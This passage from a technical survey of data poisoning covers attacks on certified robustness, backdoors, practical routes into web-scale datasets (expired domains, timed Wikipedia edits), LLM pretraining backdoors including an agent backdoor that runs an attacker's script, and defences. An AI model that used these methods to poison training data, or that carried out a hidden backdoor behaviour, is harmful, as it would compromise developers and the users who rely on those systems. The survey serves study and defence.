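The standard form of the guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from an ordinary network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns f's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input x, made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. That answer stays the same under every change to x whose Euclidean length is less than

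r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25, if f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign picture "stop" and 1% "speed limit", the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58. If poisoned training data changes those shares to 93% and 7%, the radius is 0.125 × (1.48 + 1.48) ≈ 0.37. The prediction is "stop" in both cases and both certificates are valid, but the second covers only smaller changes. A radius of 0.58 covers a change of 148 brightness levels (out of 255) to one pixel value, or about 15 levels to each of 100 values. A radius of 0.37 covers a change of 94 levels to one value, or about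 9 levels to each of 100.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A change δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the base classifiers that label a share p_A of the original cloud "stop", the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, it labels this share "stop":

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For a change of length 0.5, the worst-case share is 0.63 if p_A was 0.99, so "stop" still wins. If p_A was 0.93, the share could be as low as 0.30. The radius is the length at which the worst-case share falls to one half.

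Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. They set p_B to 1 − p_A. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

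The theorem assumes nothing about f or its training. But the radius is large only if f classifies noisy copies of an input consistently, and a network trained without such noise usually doesn't. Developers therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images. Since the training data affects p_A and the radius, a poisoner can attack the radius by altering that data.

### Poison that shrinks the radius

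For a linear classifier with two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing changes no predictions and that the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the earlier nearest-mean example, the class means are 0 and 10 and the boundary is at 5, so an input at 7 has a certified radius of 2. If an attacker moves every class B training example up by 1 and keeps its label, the boundary moves to 5.5. The model still assigns the input at 7 to class B, but the certified radius falls to 1.5.

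Mehra and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack of this kind for deep networks. Its aim is close to that of a stability attack, but it concentrates on one class. The attack has five steps:

1. Choose a target class. The attacker's objective is to lower its average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero.
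2. Start from clean training images of that class, keep their correct labels, and limit the pixel changes so that a person would not see them.
3. Train a model on the current data with a robust training method, as the victim would.
4. Estimate how changes to the poisoned images would affect the trained model's certified radius, and adjust the images to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The attacker again faces a bilevel problem, with robust training as the inner problem. Vote counts provide no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack has to replace them with a smoother quantity, such as the network's average predicted probabilities over noisy copies of the input.

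The choice of inner problem matters a great deal. Poison made for ordinary training cut accuracy on the target class in CIFAR-10 from 92.71% to 0.36% when the victim trained normally, but the same kind of poison only cut it from 88.84% to 88.38% when the victim trained with Gaussian noise. A plausible explanation is that the noise masks the poison, since σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 brightness levels and the poison is too faint to see. But noise is not a reliable defense. It barely helped in Tao and colleagues' tests of availability attacks, perhaps because they used less of it.

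Poison made for robust training reduced the target class's average certified radius by more than 30%. Mehra and colleagues tested three training methods: plain Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, and MACER, which maximises certified radii directly. Poison made for one method also lowered the radius under the others, and it transferred to other architectures, including the deeper ResNet-56 and ResNet-110.

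The heavier version of the attack altered every training image in the target class, which in CIFAR-10 is 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Another version altered 1% of the training data. The experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10 because solving the bilevel problem for ImageNet would have taken too much computation. No independent team seems to have published a replication.

TechTalks' *Adversarial machine learning* (2021), based on an interview with Mehra, describes the poisoned models as highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. The smaller radius alone does not prove this, because it is a lower bound on the change an evader needs, and the change actually needed could be much larger.

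### Reading an average radius

A drop of about 30% in average radius can also mean either that p_A is slightly lower for every image or, worse, that the model misclassifies some of them. Suppose every image in the target class starts with p_A = 0.99. If poisoning lowers p_A to 0.95 for all of them, the average radius falls by 29% and accuracy stays at 100%. If poisoning instead makes the model misclassify three images in ten without affecting the rest, the average radius falls by 30% and accuracy drops to 70%.

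Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, recommend abandoning average certified radius because easy images dominate it. Raising p_A, the probability of the top class under noise, from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7σ, roughly as much as raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.76. In one example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies per input, a classifier that always returns the same class is right half the time but gets an average radius of 0.913. A classifier that is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9 for the correct class, gets 0.909.

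Sun and colleagues suggest reporting how p_A is distributed across the test set. For a poisoned model, this would show whether the attack had slightly lowered p_A on easy images or caused the model to misclassify hard ones.

### Backdoors that remove certificates

Mehra and colleagues' attack lowers the certified radius on clean images, so a developer who knows what radius to expect for each class could notice it. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) use a trigger, so the damage appears only on inputs that contain it. They studied certifiers that calculate bounds on a network's outputs layer by layer, without random noise. A system that uses such a certifier abstains when it cannot certify a prediction, then relies on a fallback, often a person.

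The attacker puts a white 4 × 4 square on some images, gives each a random label, and adds them to the training set, in a quantity equal to 1% of the clean data. Because the labels are random, the network's scores for images with the square tend to lie close together, and the certifier cannot prove that small pixel changes will leave the top class unchanged. On MNIST, with adversarial training and a limit of 0.02 on the change to each pixel, the share of images with the square that received a certificate fell from 92.3% to 15.7%, while the share for clean images fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%. The largest drop in any of the experiments was 95 percentage points.

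The certifier is right to abstain, so the attack does not break any guarantee. The harm comes from the fallback used when the certifier abstains. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertified malware checks to human reviewers. An attacker who gets the trigger into a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers.

Some versions of smoothing clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Training a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so many users download one, which gives the attacker another means of attack. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), Li, Pang and colleagues computed a faint pattern that fools a stand-in classifier. Then, without changing the victim's classifier, they trained the diffusion model to preserve that pattern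 while removing noise.

Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 59.8% to 8.7% on images with the pattern, but only from 61.4% to 59.8% on clean images. They also describe a version of the attack that poisons the data on which the victim fine-tunes a clean diffusion model.

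With the backdoor, the reported certified accuracy on triggered images is higher at radius 1.0 (17.4%) than at radius 0.5, which looks wrong. A single model at one noise level cannot produce this result, because any certificate for radius 1.0 also covers radius 0.5. The two figures presumably come from different settings, although the paper gives only one value of σ.

### Valid certificates for wrong predictions

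A poisoned model can also issue a sound certificate for a wrong answer, which, unlike a lost certificate, gives the user no warning. In the earlier example, one poisoned point moved the boundary from 0 to 0.8 and changed the class of the input at 0.4. With σ = 0.25, the clean model would classify 94.5% of that input's noisy copies as positive, and the poisoned model would classify 94.5% as negative. Both would give a radius of 0.4, so the certificate would not show which answer is right.

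*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a robustness certificate for a confidently wrong model guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at prediction time, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Certified accuracy also accounts for correctness, but only on a labelled test set. If that set contains no triggers, the score does not measure how the model performs on inputs that have one.

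Lorenz and colleagues trained five models with a method that optimises the certifier's own bounds, each with a different limit on pixel changes. After poisoning, these models classified on average only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly. Yet for the model with the largest limit, 0.05, the certifier certified 93.6% of predictions on triggered images. Even if that model produced all of the five models' correct answers, its accuracy would be at most 44%, so at least about half of the triggered images had a certificate for the wrong digit. The model probably predicted the same digit for nearly every image with the trigger square.

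A large radius is not evidence of a correct answer either. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images at prediction time with smooth changes that were hard to see but larger than the radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the misclassified images had an average radius of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for natural images. The attacked images had the larger average at all four noise levels on CIFAR-10, but at only one of three on ImageNet. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) objects to the common description of the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because that description implies that nobody has already tampered with the input.

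Certificates rule out some backdoors. If a poisoned model classifies a clean stop sign correctly with a certified radius of 0.58, no trigger of length less than 0.58 can change that answer, whatever the training data contained. But most triggers are longer. A 3 × 3 white patch on a colour image changes 27 values and has a length of 2.6 if each value rises by 0.5. A faint trigger that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels has a length of 1.7. Both exceed 0.95, the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25. Noise may still disrupt such triggers in practice, but *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) found that backdoors remained effective in smoothed classifiers at some noise levels.

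This kind of certificate does not cover targeted poisoning, because the attacker never alters the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends certificates to changes in the training set by combining randomised training with smoothing at prediction time.

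## What the attacker must know and control

A poisoning attack's success rate depends on the access that the experiment gives the attacker. This access includes control of a share of the training data and its labels, knowledge of the clean data and of the victim's architecture and training method, and sometimes the ability to alter inputs at prediction time. The success rate also depends on whether the victim trains a network from scratch or fine-tunes an existing one. Changing a single assumption can cut the rate from around 90% to below 10%. However, some attacks on language models assume little more than the ability to publish text on the web.

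### Attacks under ordinary training conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested four attacks on image classifiers under changed conditions. Two are targeted: feature collision and Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope method, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The other two plant backdoors that respond to a small patch, without changing any labels. The clean-label backdoor alters training images with an evasion attack and then adds the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training data and instead changes images slightly so that their features resemble those of patched images.

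The researchers first reproduced each attack in conditions close to those of its original paper, then changed one condition at a time. Each number in the table is the success rate over 100 trials.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, random crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
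| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 brightness levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two entries equal the baseline only because the original conditions already included the change. The convex polytope attack already had a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor already used different architectures for attacker and victim. For the convex polytope attack with the standard optimiser, the paper's main text gives 19%, but its detailed results give 12%.

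The second row is probably the most important in practice, because most people train image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent and random crops and flips. The original tests of the two targeted attacks did not include victims who train this way. The pixel limit matters because some of the original "clean-label" images were visibly altered, and one feature-collision poison made from a picture of a cat was unrecognisable.

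Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. The attacker has a ResNet-18, can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and poisons 1% of the training images. In one version, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains only its last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. In the other, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 images. The from-scratch figures are averages over three architectures, including the attacker's.

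| Attack | Last layer only, known architecture | Last layer only, unknown architecture | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

In the table, bullseye polytope is a serious threat to a victim who fine-tunes the last layer of a network the attacker also has, and nearly harmless to the other victims. On TinyImageNet, however, it succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching, so which attack works better depends on the dataset.

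The 26% for gradient matching is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with twice the pixel limit. In their 2026 re-evaluation, Xu and colleagues took their attacks from this benchmark but let the attacker know the clean training set, the architecture and the training scheme. Their results averaged 79%, with large differences between targets. They chose these conditions to measure the strongest threat, so the average is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

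The benchmark's pixel limit also applies to any patch in the training images and makes the patch very faint, so the low figures for the two backdoors don't show that backdoors are hard to plant. With a full-contrast checkerboard, Gao and colleagues had a 100% success rate under ordinary training.

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can compute the poison on several networks. With 250 poisoned images among 2,500, feature collision computed on one network succeeded 93% of the time against that architecture and 17% against an unknown one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues computed it on several networks, the rates were 79% and 69%. Using several networks therefore made the attack much less dependent on knowing the architecture, although 10% of the images is a large share to control.

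### The share of the data

The share of training data that is poisoned is, alone, a poor measure of what the attacker needs. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's success rate rose from 6% to 92%.

Availability attacks need to poison a much larger share of the training data, because the victim model learns the correct rule from every clean image. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) compared seven of these attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack by Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 8.2% when it poisoned every training image, but only to 87.2% when it poisoned 80% of them. None of the seven reduced accuracy below 86% at the 80% level. Stability attacks are similarly weak when most of the data is clean.

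Yu and Sakuma suggest that the usual objective conflicts with the victim's training when some of the data is clean, because training lowers the loss on clean images while the attacker tries to raise it on other images from the same source. Their attack instead aims at a particular set of bad parameters. The attacker first trains a deliberately poor model on a mixture of clean images and images with random wrong labels. The attacker then restores the correct labels and perturbs those images so that each step of ordinary training on the mixture brings the parameters closer to those of the poor model.

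This attack lowered accuracy from about 94% to 60.2% with 80% of the images poisoned, to 72.0% with 40%, and only to 88.4% with 20%. It also needs large changes, of up to 25 brightness levels per pixel. With the usual limit of 8, poisoning 80% of the images lowered accuracy only to 90.9%.

The attacker gained little from knowing the victim's clean images. With 80% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 57.8% when the attacker had those exact images and 60.2% when they used other images from the same distribution. With 40% poisoned, the figures were 71.5% and 72.0%. Using a different architecture from the victim's also did little to weaken the attack. With 80% of the data poisoned using a small three-layer network, four larger victim networks reached accuracies between 54.8% and 62.6%. Poison computed on the small network lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy more than poison computed on another ResNet-18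 did.

### Guessing the learning method

A wrong guess about the learning method hurts the attack more. In supervised learning, a network learns directly from labelled images. In contrastive learning, it first learns without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. The developer then uses the labels only to train a simple classifier on those features.

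Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8 and trained victim models with six methods. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for four of them, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. SimCLR and BYOL learn features without labels, while supervised contrastive learning uses labels to decide which images should have similar features.

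| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Error-minimising noise, made for supervised learning | 18.5% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| The attack by Fowl and colleagues | 6.9% | 60.6% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Made for SimCLR | 93.8% | 94.2% | 38.7% | 87.3% |
| Made for both kinds of learning | 37.3% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 38.6% |

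Error-minimising noise changes each image to make its label easier to predict, so that the network learns the noise instead of the image's content. It severely reduces the accuracy of supervised networks but barely affects those trained in other ways. Poison made for SimCLR works on SimCLR but has little effect on supervised networks, or even on BYOL, a closely related method.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the poisons work. Poison for supervised learning usually adds patterns that a very simple classifier could separate by class, which gives the network a shortcut to the labels. Poison for contrastive learning disrupts the comparison between two versions of one picture. The absence of labels can't fully explain the difference, because supervised contrastive learning uses labels and still reached 89.0% on the error-minimising noise.

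The attack in the last row switches between the two kinds of learning while it adjusts a single set of perturbations. Across all six methods, the highest accuracy a victim reached was 41.7%. The attack is less effective against supervised learning than the more specialised attack, leaving the victim with 37.3% accuracy rather than 6.9%. This drawback did not appear on TinyImageNet, where no method exceeded 4.6%. The attacker must still perturb nearly all of the data, because accuracy rose sharply as soon as Liu and colleagues left some images clean.

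### Images without control of their captions

An attacker has less need to control the labels when the dataset is so large that it already contains suitable ones. Someone who takes over a web address listed in LAION-400M can replace the image but not its caption, which is fixed in the published index. Earlier attacks on models trained on such data assumed that the attacker could control both the image and the caption.

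Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested an attacker who controls only the images. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains could be bought for $1,000 in total, then replaced those images in their own copy of the dataset. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the data, the trained model misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60% of tests. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as sexual content, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The first result covers only ten classes and one model architecture, but it shows that an attacker does not need to control the captions.

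### Ways into a training set

The same paper describes two ways to get poison into public datasets. The first is to buy expired domains. LAION-400M was released in 2021, and 0.71% of its images were on expired domains by August 2022. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images for at most $60 a year, and at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images, for $1,000. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

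This attack works only if people keep downloading the images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a replaced image, but three datasets released in 2023 had none.

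The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady rate, so Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied. Roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour, so a malicious edit often stays up long enough to be included.

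"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and into a median of 8.2% across other languages. The researchers made no edits, and acknowledged that blocked accounts and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures. English Wikipedia makes up about 1.5% of the Pile, a text dataset, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.1% of the dataset.

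An attacker can also publish a lot of material and wait for a crawler to collect it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models. To show that the pages affected a model, one would also need to know how many of them passed the developer's filters and how the model would have answered without them.

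Companies also train on what their users send them, such as emails and uploaded files. The 2008 attack on SpamBayes depended on this. Attackers could similarly submit false feedback when developers train models on people's ratings of answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite several demonstrations of attacks on such preference data. They add that an attacker could join the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but say that how practical this is has been studied less than how practical web poisoning is.

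A third party that supplies a finished dataset has far more control than any of these attackers. An ordinary web source tends to supply only a small share of the images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would control only 0.01% of the images.

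### The 250-document study

Whether 0.01% is a serious limit depends on how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs changes with dataset size. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more documents. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

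The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained each of these versions from three random starts, which made 72 models in total.

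Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted an increase of 50 as a success.

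The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Further experiments supported the main finding. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

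A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the response. Attacks without a trigger can behave differently. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The design of the fine-tuning experiments also favoured a constant number of poisoned examples. They included one refused harmful request for every poisoned one, and the additional clean data was harmless instructions that did not compete with the backdoor.

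However, the language-switching backdoor in the Pythia models slowly weakened when the researchers continued training them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

The main experiment also tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which requires no knowledge or planning and which researchers can measure immediately after pretraining. Commercial models then go through further training to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents can make a finished assistant do whatever an attacker wants.

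Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and the attacker could change the script at any time.

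With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle agent and 13.1% for the smallest, and unpoisoned models never issued the command. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. That could still be enough for a real attacker, because an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

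This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. At the lowest rate tested, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent's success rate was still above zero. So a complicated backdoor can survive later training, but apparently needs much more poison to work reliably. The experiment gave every model the same amount of text, so it doesn't test whether the amount of poison needed stays constant as datasets grow.

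The attacker in this study did not know the architecture or the conversation format that the developer would use. One kind of poison imitated conversations in other formats. The other was ordinary prose that stated the rule, such as a note about a software change, and it was considerably more effective in most configurations. An attacker who describes a behaviour in prose may therefore not need to guess the victim's format.

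### Access at prediction time

A small backdoor trigger is easier to hide than a large one but less effective. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8 × 8 pixel patch and 20% with a 3 × 3 patch. The clean-label backdoor depended less on size, succeeding 100% of the time with the larger patch and 86% with the smaller.

For targeted poisoning, the attacker must know in advance exactly what the target input will look like. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for the convex polytope attack. Someone who wanted a camera to misidentify a particular car would face larger changes, such as different angles and lighting.

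An attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger that the victim will supply. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on the computers of a company with that name. For the largest agent, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path, even though the test paths had not appeared in the poisoned data.

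The gap between the two tests may not be due to the trigger alone, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in extra text attached to an unrelated task. But the result does show that a backdoor attacker does not always need to control inputs at prediction time.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website operators to add links that lead AI companies' web crawlers to poisoned text. Futurism describes its aim as sabotaging AI models and reports, citing a source who spoke to The Register, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register's article, the 250-document study inspired the campaign.

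That study offers weak support for the campaign's aim. Its models wrote gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, although The Register summarised the study as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. An attack that damages a model's answers in general is an availability attack. In the image experiments, such attacks lost most of their effect when a fifth of the data was clean, and a campaign of volunteers would control far less than four fifths of the web. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks made faint changes to pictures, while Poison Fountain uses text.

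Nobody seems to have published a measured effect. To measure one, researchers would need to know how many websites take part, how much of the text passes developers' filters, and how a model trained on that text compares with one trained without it.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so the false answer does not show that anyone had poisoned the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues had earlier looked for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison image datasets and found none, since the one domain that fitted the pattern was serving advertisements.

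### What each attack assumes

The table compares the access that the main attacks require. The amounts come from the principal experiments and are not minimum requirements.

| Attack | Poisoned material | Knowledge or control needed | Access at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One correctly labelled image if only the last layer trains, about 50 if every layer does | The target input and the victim's feature extractor, or a similar one | None |
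| Gradient matching | 0.05% to 1% of images, correctly labelled | The target input and a trained model similar to the victim's | None |
| Availability attack on images | Nearly all images, correctly labelled | Similar clean data and the victim's learning method | None |
| Stability attack | Nearly all images, correctly labelled | Similar clean data and the victim's approximate training budget | A small change to the input |
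| Attack on certified radius | 1% of images, or all of one class | The victim's robust training method, or a similar one | None to shrink the radius |
| Patch backdoor with wrong labels | About 1% to 10% of images | Control of the labels | The patch |
| Backdoor through a clean teacher | About 1% to 9% of the student's images | The teacher's predictions and gradients | The patch |
| BackWeak | The teacher model | Control of the teacher's training | A faint trigger |
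| DoorPing | The condensed dataset | Control of the condensation process | The trigger |
| Subliminal learning | All the fine-tuning text | The same base model as the victim, or a closely related one | None |
| Phantom Transfer | All the answers in the fine-tuning data | A teacher model to write the answers | None |
| Gibberish backdoor in pretraining | 250 documents | A way to get text into the training data | The trigger phrase |
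| Agent backdoor in pretraining | 0.1% of the text | A way to get text into the training data | None if the victim's own files supply the trigger |

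## Defences that act on the training data and the training run

All of these attacks require poisoned data or a poisoned model to enter the victim's training. A defender can try to keep poison out when collecting data, filter it out before training, limit its effect during training or repair the finished model. Only some of these defences are proven to work, and each proof covers a particular kind of attacker.

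### Provenance records and file hashes

A provenance record states where each training example came from, who labelled it and who has handled it since. Published file hashes let a developer reject a replaced image, because changing a single pixel changes the hash. Checking the hashes stops an attacker who buys an expired domain after the dataset's release to replace the images hosted there. It also stops an attacker who intercepts a clean condensed dataset and passes on an altered copy, if the victim gets the hashes directly from the dataset's maker.

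A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher hashed. It doesn't help if the data was poisoned before it was hashed, as in a Wikipedia snapshot that contains a malicious edit, and a supplier who poisons its own dataset can publish correct hashes. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as images that a website has recompressed, so strict checking makes the dataset smaller.

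Image hashes don't protect labels. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam studied FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the trained model classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. Every training image would have passed a hash check because FLIP leaves the images unchanged. Hashing the label file would reveal later tampering, but not false labels from the annotators who wrote it.

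### Filters and the attacks that evade them

Filters usually assume that poison looks different from clean data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attack could still do after such a filter. Their defender discards every example outside an accepted set F, for instance those too far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. There are n clean examples, and the attacker adds qn more. The bound rests on three observations:

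1. With enough data, the loss on test data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so including the poison's loss can only raise the total.
3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so any other model θ has a total at least as high. Against a fixed θ, the most harmful attack puts every poisoned example at the accepted point with the highest loss.

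Together they give, approximately,

test loss ≤ min_θ [average clean loss of θ + q × max_{(x, y) in F} ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on every accepted example. An attacker who adds 30% more data can then raise the test loss to at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. With the loss function in these experiments, the error rate never exceeds the loss, so the error rate is at most 9%.

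Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class averages. With q at 30%, the certified error was 7% for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. A real defender has to estimate the averages from data that may contain poison, so an attacker can shift them until the filter accepts harmful points. This raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the animals. Both tasks were still certifiably safe when q was 5% or less.

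Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the defence used the true averages. Reviews contain many words that are irrelevant to the verdict, so the attacker has more choice of poison that the defence will accept.

The bound assumes that the filter removes few important clean examples and that the loss is convex, which excludes deep networks. A defender also needs access to the clean data to compute it. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing filters in advance than for certifying a deployed model.

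Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then set out to evade five common filters. These remove examples that

- lie far from their class average,
- lie far from it along the line joining the two class averages,
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- lie far from their nearest neighbours, or
- don't fit the few directions in which most of the data varies.

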